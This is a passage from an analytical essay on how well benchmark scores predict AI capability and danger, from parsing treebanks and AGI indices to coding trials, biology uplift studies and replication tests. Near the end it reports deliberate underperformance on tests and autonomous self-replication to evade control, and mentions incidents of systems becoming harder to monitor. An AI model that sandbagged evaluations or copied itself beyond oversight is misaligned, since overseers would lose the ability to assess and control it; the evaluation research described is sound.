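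Adel and colleagues also found that which system came first depended on whether the parser could give an item more than one root. In their treebank, 545 of the 1,918 test items have more than one root, often because the item contains more than one full clause. The existing supervised parser could produce only one root per item and scored 87.5, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash. When they let the same parser produce several roots, without retraining it, it scored 89.3 and overtook Gemini.

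Gemini sometimes lost marks for giving the meaning of a word instead of its form. The Arabic word for "students" is feminine singular in form but refers to several people and behaves as a masculine plural. When Adel and colleagues asked for grammatical features, Gemini often answered masculine plural, even with ten examples in the prompt, while the annotation called for feminine singular.

Conventions explain less of the shortfall in the African languages. With five examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right governor for 73.0% of words, compared with 84.4% for Stanza. It had particular trouble with chains of auxiliary verbs, such as "don … dey … fit … go" in Nigerian Pidgin. In SUD, each word in this chain governs the next, but Gemini attached them all at one level. Buzaaba and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has difficulty with the construction itself. Some of the error could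 still come from convention, because UD generally attaches such words directly to the main verb. The researchers also used fewer examples in these tests and picked them at random, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap similar examples would have closed.

The low scores without examples are poor evidence that a model lacks grammar. In the models tested so far, conventions seem to account for most of the shortfall in Arabic and much of it in English. Real gaps in grammatical knowledge may explain more of the shortfall in the African results.

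### Looking for trees inside the model

Researchers can also look for grammar in a model's internal states, without asking it to draw anything. As a model reads a sentence, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a small program that learns to read some property, such as a tree, from these numbers. One common design, the structural probe, looks for a matrix B that makes distances between words match distances in the tree:

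‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's representations of two words, and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between them. In the correct telescope tree, "man" and "saw" are one link apart and "man" and "telescope" are three. Once the probe has estimated all the distances, a program joins the closest words into a tree and counts how many of its links are correct.

If models rely on such trees, one might expect those with more accurate trees to make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe on Penn sentences and applied them to BLiMP, the grammar test built from sentence pairs. They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's BLiMP score from the accuracy of its trees.

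| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Structural, with a restricted matrix | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Governing word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose trees were ten points more accurate scored 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP scores that tree accuracy explains, corrected for chance, which can make it slightly negative. None of the three relationships was statistically significant.

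The experiment covered only 32 models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. The result for the structural probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. But even a correlation of 0.57 would make the probe a fairly weak guide to how well a particular model judges grammar.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined 13 types of grammatical rule separately. Tree accuracy significantly predicted scores on only one, the rule that makes "Many girls insulted themselves" correct and "Many girls insulted herself" wrong. They doubt that this result means much, because a control probe trained to recover similarities between word meanings, with no grammar involved, significantly predicted scores on a different rule.

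They then looked at individual sentences. To choose between "is" and "are", for example, a model should need the link between the verb and its subject. On four hard sets of sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe found the important link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. For most models, on three of the four sets, the probe or the model, but not both, succeeded in about 40% to 60% of cases.

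The models may still use grammar to judge sentences, but store grammatical relations in a form that these simple probes cannot read. A probe may also find information that the model never uses, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether changing the internal states changed the model's judgements. Their experiment shows that a tree recovered from inside a model is another proxy for its grammatical skill, and apparently not a very good one.

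### Grammatical judgements

The models seem to have learned a lot of grammar if we ignore trees and look only at which sentences they rate as more likely. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on models built with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The average score on BLiMP was 72%, where guessing would give 50%, and many of the models were small or old. The best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. The median model scored above 85% on agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, but below 75% on several kinds of rule that depend on meaning as well as form, such as where words like "any" and "ever" can appear.

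Models can sometimes get these pairs right through word associations. Graichen and colleagues note that performance on agreement often drops when the words are rare or invented, which suggests that models partly rely on having seen similar word combinations. The evidence also covers a narrow range of languages and models. About 69% of the reviewed articles study only English, and 30% of the results come from the original BERT. The review stops at July 2025.

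We also can't tell from a model's preference between two sentences how the model arrived at it. To find out, researchers have to intervene in the model, as only 19% of the studies did. Graichen and colleagues describe one such experiment, by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024), on Google's Gemma 2B. They identified the parts of the model that handle agreement between subject and verb. When they shifted the activity of those parts on a Spanish sentence towards their activity on an English one, the model switched the verb between singular and plural. In this case, the model used an internal record of a grammatical property to choose its words.

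What language models have shown about parsing is therefore consistent with the view that understanding requires grammar. On this view, the models have learned to keep track of which words go together, and they would understand much less if they hadn't. Parsing tests failed as a proxy for understanding, on this view, because they measured whether a system could produce a parse tree. The evidence doesn't prove the view, however. To show that grammar is necessary, researchers would have to remove a model's grammatical knowledge without damaging anything else and find that its understanding suffered.

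### Needing a skill and displaying it

A system can need a skill without needing to display it in a prescribed form. The old pipeline had to produce a tree in the expected notation to use a sentence's grammar, because the program that worked out the meaning could read the grammar only from such a tree. Nothing inside a language model has to read a Penn tree, so the model can use grammatical relations in whatever form it has learned. It needs the annotators' notation only when someone asks for it.

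A model can also be better at reading a notation than at writing it. *Scoring Both Directions* (2026) tests two Anthropic models on a formal notation for the meaning of sentences. The models could turn the notation into sentences but could not reliably turn sentences into the notation. More examples and extended thinking did not close the gap. An evaluator who had tried only the second task might have concluded that the models did not understand the notation.

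A failed test therefore supports a rule-out argument only if the target requires the skill and a system with the skill would have shown it on the test. Evaluators can check the second condition by changing the form of the test but not the skill it tests. They can add examples of the notation, mark the answers under another scheme, or ask a plain question about the relation in dispute, as PETE did for parsers. If the score changes a lot, as it did when Gemini 3.6 Flash gained 15 points from ten Arabic examples, the first score partly measured how well the system knew the form.

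## Component tests as evidence of general capability

Evaluators now test language models on mathematics, programming, science and many other skills, but rarely on parsing. They often want to infer from the scores how capable a model is in general. No single test covers general capability, so they have to combine scores. Any way of combining them depends on assumptions about how the skills relate to one another and to the work people want done.

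### Adding up a list of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To test for this, it uses a list of abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and those into narrower ones, such as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests that psychologists give to people, and awarded up to ten points for each ability, with a total of 100 meaning AGI.

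| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old now. Mollick tried Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and judged it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). Mollick used a different definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick still found the model's abilities uneven, but its weak spots were harder to describe because they no longer showed up as simple errors.

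The total depends on how the scores are averaged. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, so a model could score 90 without being able to store new memories. An assistant that forgot each day's work overnight would be less useful than that score suggests. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person overall, and compares models' totals under different kinds of average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because at least one of its scores is zero. The harmonic mean in bracket F1 similarly limits how much high precision can make up for low recall, or the reverse.

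How useful a model is depends on which abilities a job requires, so no choice of average can determine it. The parsing score was informative when an application relied on the parse and parsing errors were what limited its performance. The AGI score isn't tied to a particular application, so we can't check either condition. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not directly predict automation.

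Tests like these are useful for people partly because human abilities tend to be correlated, so we can estimate untested abilities from a few results. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. When scores are that uneven, a high score on one ability is poor evidence about the others.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate questions as well as models. They wrote 18 scales for a question's demands, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. In a well-known puzzle, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the solver must say where she will look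 for it. The puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their consensus, averaging 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They worked out how often the model succeeded at each level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

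P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the question's demand, a is the model's ability, and k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the model has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

Llama's estimated ability, unlike its average score, does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of the 699 hardest questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its estimated ability of 4.3. The Penn Treebank score was an average, so it gave rare constructions hardly any weight.

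The scale for length deals with another distortion. A test maker can make a question harder without requiring more skill at arithmetic by putting ten easy additions into it and giving credit only if all ten answers are right.

One can compare a model's profile with the demands of a new question. If a model's four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. In practice, Zhou and colleagues trained a small prediction program for each model to estimate the model's chance of success from the question's ratings and how hard the answer is to guess.

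They compared these programs with others that learned directly from the question text. On tasks like those in the training data, their programs separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative and gave probabilities considerably closer to the actual success rates. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, their programs predicted substantially better than the best alternative and far better than the model's average score.

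Unlike the AGI total, the demand ratings estimate which abilities a task relies on and which of them is likely to hold the model back. So far, though, Zhou and colleagues have shown only that results on some test questions predict results on others, and they leave interactive tests in realistic settings to later work. Their questions contain only text and mostly ask for facts, and most of the benchmarks hardly call for understanding other minds or reasoning about space. A model with an excellent profile could still fail at a job that involves either.

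### Inferring hidden abilities from the scores

Zhou and colleagues decided in advance which abilities to rate. *Factor analysis*, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, instead starts with the scores and looks for hidden abilities that could explain why they rise and fall together. In the simplest version, every test depends on one hidden ability F:

score on test i = λᵢ × F + errorᵢ

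The loading λᵢ measures how strongly test i depends on F. The error covers everything specific to that test, including mistakes in its answers. If the errors are unrelated and all scores are on a common scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

Suppose many models take three tests, and the correlations are 0.72 between the first and second, 0.63 between the first and third, and 0.56 between the second and third. The square of the first test's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The other two loadings are 0.8 and 0.7. The hidden ability therefore accounts for 81% of the variance on the first test but 49% on the third. With dozens of tests, a program searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations, and adds a second or third hidden ability if one isn't enough. A researcher then names each hidden ability after the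 tests that load on it, such as "mathematical ability" if algebra, geometry and arithmetic all do.

But the calculation shows only that the tests have something in common, which for language models may be size. Suppose translation and arithmetic are unrelated skills among models of equal size, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with size because larger models are better at both. Across models of all sizes, the two skills will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Factor analysis will find a strong shared ability that would disappear if we compared only models of one size. More or better training can have the same effect, as it may have had with RoBERTa. Psychologists had less of this problem because people vary much less in size than language models, which can differ by a factor of a thousand.

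Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the existing methods for inferring ability from benchmark scores each leave something out. Ordinary factor models ignore model size, so the main ability they find tends to be a proxy for size. Another method comes from research on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training. This method reduces benchmark scores to a few numbers and uses them to predict results on other tests. But it treats every difference between scores as meaningful, including differences caused by flawed questions or chance, so its estimates fit the original tests too closely.

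Kearns combined the two methods so that size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. In simplified form:

ability = b × log(size) + everything else that affects the ability
score = λ × ability + error

Kearns fitted all three kinds of statistical model to scores on the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable AI models. The combined model fitted the scores better than the ordinary factor models on measures that penalize complexity, and it no longer produced the dominant factor that had seemed to represent model size. It also predicted scores on parts of the benchmark left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. Because those parts come from the same benchmark, the thesis provides better evidence about similar tests than about practical work.

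A factor that stands for model size may still predict performance on a new task quite well across models of very different sizes. It is least useful for choosing between two models of similar size, because they differ little in what it mostly tracks (restriction of range). It will also mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of reasoning ability to judge whether a particular way of training improved reasoning.

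A single index can hide differences that matter to its users even if it measures something real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a general capability index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so someone who chose a programming assistant by the overall score would have picked the weaker one. Index scores also shift slightly. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 on 23 October, a change as large as the overall gap Lee had reported between the two models.

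### What a claim of ability implies

When a researcher calls a factor or a test score "reasoning", readers expect a high scorer to also handle unfamiliar problems and have related abilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) asks what would justify these expectations and compares three accounts of test validity.

On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow skills such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben thinks it would be an overreaction to stop attributing abilities to models altogether, as a strict defender of the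 account might propose, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

In the inferential account, associated with Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, evidence must support the conclusions people draw from a score. An employer who uses a reasoning test to choose a model for filling in tax forms would need evidence that high-scoring models fill them in well. Freiesleben agrees that this matters but objects that the account helps little in deciding what reasoning is. Kane also accepted that defining complex abilities requires a theory.

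Freiesleben prefers the oldest of the three, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They held that an ability gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations with other abilities and with observable performance. We might expect reasoning, for example, to correlate strongly with working memory and only weakly with emotional intelligence. So a claim that a model reasons well is also a claim about how it will do on other tests.

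Freiesleben turns this into a procedure. Researchers first write down the network, including the narrow tasks that make up each ability. They then design a test for each task and check that its questions are representative, that its results agree with other tests of the same task, and that it predicts any real outcome people want to use it to forecast. Next, they combine these tests into scores for each ability and compare how the scores correlate across many models with the correlations the network predicts. If the correlations don't match, they revise the tests or the network and start again.

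That last step is the weak point, because a conflict can have more than one cause. GPT-5, for example, got 7 out of 10 for reasoning and 4 for working memory. The tests might be poor, or the two abilities might be less closely connected in language models than in people. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since benchmark makers have had less practice at validation than psychologists. A sceptic could answer that researchers who may revise both the tests and the network can eventually make almost any network fit. Some of the checks are also too easy to pass when the subjects are language models. If larger models do better at nearly everything, a positive correlation between reasoning and memory is weak support for the network. It would be stronger evidence if abilities that ought to be unrelated were unrelated among models of similar size.

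Parsing researchers were slow to test such links. The PETE questions and the protein experiments came more than ten years after the first Penn Treebank scores.

Benchmark makers today often leave the same gap. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table gives the share of benchmarks with each feature. The second figure is calculated from the paper's finding that 52.2% of the definitions were widely agreed and 47.8% were contested.

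| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability or behaviour it tests | 78.2% |
| Defines it in a widely agreed way | about 41% |
| Presents evidence that it measures its target | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

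A contested definition can be acceptable. People disagree about what counts as harmless, for example, but stating one definition at least tells readers what the score refers to. The 22% that offer no definition are harder to defend, because nobody can check whether a test measures something its makers haven't specified. The low use of statistics means many papers rank models without showing that the differences are larger than chance would produce.

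These counts are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024, so it excludes many newer tests of whole tasks.

### From passing tests to useful software

Programming offers the best chance to compare a component score with the outcomes people care about. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the standard programming benchmarks, consists of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model writes a patch (a change to the code) and succeeds if the patch passes a set of automated tests. Some people read a score of 60% as a sign that the model could solve 60% of such problems at work.

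METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked this reading by showing patches to maintainers, the people who decide whether a project uses them. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches from five models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Like treebank annotators, experienced maintainers did not always agree with earlier decisions, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68.

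Even with that allowance, the maintainers' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the original problem.

The benchmark still tracked large improvements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model in the study, passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, passed on 63. Maintainers also approved more of the newer models' work, though approvals may have risen more slowly than test scores. The benchmark was less informative about models with similar scores. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the automated tests do not measure.

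METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so we don't know how large the gap is for today's models.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers usually write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This is much like a parser losing marks for ignoring an annotation convention. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found this on only one. The review on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page nevertheless labels the benchmark "Flawed".

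An acceptable patch is useful to a programmer only if it saves time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools save time in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

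The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. At the time, the best models were solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Those scores would have been a poor guide to how much AI would help these developers, and so would the developers' own impressions. The developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well and worked to high standards, which left less room for AI to help than in many programming jobs.

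METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from more than 800 tasks. The table compares the trials.

| Developers | Start | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
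| Ten of the original 16 | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero, and both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR (2026) calls its data an unreliable signal but thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. The original slowdown was measured with older models and is no longer good evidence about current tools.

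To avoid this selection problem, researchers can give everyone the same task and some form of AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

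Saving a programmer's time may also help a company less than expected. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. In parsing, too, a better component stopped helping once something else limited the application.

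### Testing the whole task

A parser was useful only as part of a larger program, but a language model can both answer exam questions and do the work they are meant to test for. Evaluators can therefore give it the whole task and rely less on inferring its capability from component tests.

The Remote Labor Index is a test of this kind. It gives AI agents complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at the index's launch, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Some of that rise may be due to better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Scaffolding affects the score much as the program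 that turned parses into answers affected PETE results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A later round included their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in that round met the standard for an employee. The index may well have ranked the models correctly, but it couldn't show how far the best one was from meeting that standard.

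A whole-task score is still a proxy for general capability. The first Epoch test had 11 tasks from one small research organization, and a model could do all of them well and still fail as a nurse's assistant or an accountant. But generalizing from some kinds of work to others is a much smaller step than generalizing from producing Penn Treebank parse trees to understanding language.

The parsing studies compared only a handful of parsers at a time. Because a single model can now attempt every test, evaluators can run hundreds of models on the same component tests and whole tasks, then calculate how well the component scores predict whole-task performance. They can also check whether the prediction holds among models of similar size, or among only the best models, where the parsing score failed as a predictor.

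A long list of good results is weaker evidence of general capability than it looks. When one model does well on twenty tests, its size and the effort its developer put into training may have raised all twenty scores together. The developer may also have trained it for many of those tests, and gains from such training do not always carry over to other work, as the mathematics experiments showed. The twenty scores are then closer to a few independent pieces of evidence than to twenty, and the model could still do badly on a different kind of test.

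## Component tests as evidence of danger or safety

A wrong inference about a dangerous ability can do far more harm than one about general capability, which may leave a company with the wrong programming assistant. Evaluators usually can't avoid this risk by testing the whole task. For example, nobody can responsibly let a model help someone build a biological weapon to find out whether it could. Evaluators instead test component skills and use the results to argue that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

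A rule-out argument is that a model does not pose a danger because it lacks a skill. This works only if the skill is necessary for every route to the harm, including routes where a person, a tool or another model supplies what the model lacks. A rule-in argument, that a model poses a danger because it has the skill, works only if the skill is sufficient for the harm on its own.

The history of parsing is most relevant when evaluators use failure on a component test to rule out an ability. Hardly anyone in the 1990s thought that parsing was enough to understand a sentence, but language models overturned the belief that producing a parse tree was necessary. An evaluator who still held that belief in 2023 would have concluded from GPT-4's poor parse trees that it could not understand English. The same reasoning about a dangerous ability would lead an evaluator to judge a dangerous model safe.

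### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that a new system has some dangerous ability is 0.2 before anyone tests it. Evaluators give it a component test that harmless systems fail 70% of the time. Let f be the share of dangerous systems that also fail. If the new system fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

P(dangerous | failed) = 0.2f / (0.2f + 0.8 × 0.7)

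| Dangerous systems that fail the test | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.29 |

If dangerous systems never fail the component test, one failure shows that a system is not dangerous. If they fail 10% of the time, a failure is still strong evidence of safety. If they fail half the time, the evaluator learns little from a failure, because it lowers the probability that the system is dangerous only from 0.2 to 0.15.

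A dangerous system can fail the test for two reasons. It may be able to do the harm without the tested skill, or it may have the skill but not show it on the test. If 5% of dangerous systems don't need the skill, and 5% of the rest have it but don't show it, then f, the share of dangerous systems that fail, is already close to 10%. Parsing researchers could look for both kinds of error by giving the same systems questions about what sentences mean. Safety evaluators have no collection of systems known to be dangerous, so they mostly have to guess f, and the rule-out argument depends on that guess.

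Even if every dangerous system passes the test, a system that passes is still slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous, because 30% of harmless systems also pass. To conclude from a pass that a system is dangerous, evaluators would need a test that harmless systems almost never pass.

### Expert questions and laboratory work

Many evaluators use tests of expert knowledge as a proxy for how much a model could help someone misuse biology. A prominent example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 of its 279 questions that don't need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In that report, Beam's developer places the model among the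 best performers on the test and adds that the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Once models outscore experts on a component test, evaluators can no longer use it to rule out danger. It is still an open question whether a high score should count as evidence that the model would be dangerous if a novice used it.

Language models help novices a great deal on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Those with models scored more than five times as high on the VCT and about four times as high on a similar test about human pathogens.

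Laboratory work turned out differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Nobody taught either group laboratory technique or gave them a protocol, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

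The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that biologists use to carry genes into cells and that isn't known to cause disease. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

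| Measure | With language models | Internet only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the VCT | 27.7% | 5.1% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| Score on the human pathogen test | 41.3% | 10.4% | *LLM Novice Uplift* |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | Hong and colleagues |
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Hong and colleagues |

Four people completed the central tasks with language models and five without. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was larger and significant among participants who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. The group with models also got further on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

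Several things may explain why the large gains on written tests shrank in the lab. The VCT's questions use experts' vocabulary, and novices often can't spot a bad answer or ask a better follow-up question the way an expert can. In the DNA task, the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and participants who used the models were no more likely to request the right ones. Some of the necessary skills are also hard to put into words, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

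The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have helped.

The trial is good evidence that a high VCT score does not measure how much a model helps novices, but it is much weaker evidence that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. After pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval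 from 0.74 to 2.62.

Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices, and someone with laboratory training could be limited by a lack of the kind of knowledge the VCT measures.

### Splitting replication into parts

A different kind of test divides a harmful task into steps. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, which separately tests the component skills of autonomous replication. In autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help. Evaluators then have to decide what the separate results imply about the system's ability to do the whole task.

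If every part is necessary and the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the whole is the product of the separate chances:

P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system must complete ten parts and succeeds at each 90% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it can tell when a part has failed and try once more, its success rate on each part rises to 99% and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 90%. A second system always completes nine of the parts and never completes the tenth. It also averages 90%, but it never completes the whole. An average over the parts can't distinguish these cases, and the same problem arose when ten abilities were averaged into one AGI score.

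The product of the component success rates can underestimate how often the whole system succeeds, because an AI agent can notice a mistake and repair it, much as Collins's parser could recover from some of its tagger's errors. It can also be too high, because separate tests usually start each part from a clean state, while in a real attempt the system has to continue from its earlier work, including any mistakes.

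The lesson from parsing applies to the system that always fails the tenth part and so looks safe. Its failure rules out replication only if the system can't get around that part. If another route works half the time, the chance of completing the whole is 50% rather than zero. A person who wanted the system to spread could also do the missing part for it.

Passing most of the component tests therefore justifies neither conclusion. The results show which obstacles remain and give a reason to test the whole sequence. Evaluators can test replication more safely than biological misuse, by using computers cut off from the outside world.

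Even a system that could complete the whole sequence might never attempt it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models could deliberately underperform on a test when researchers prompted them to, but there was not yet evidence that they spontaneously did so or tried to replicate. AISI's later *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent incidents, one of them in AISI's own testing, in which AI systems did not behave as intended, so evaluators can rely less than before on models having no tendency to misbehave.

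### Safety scores that rise with capability

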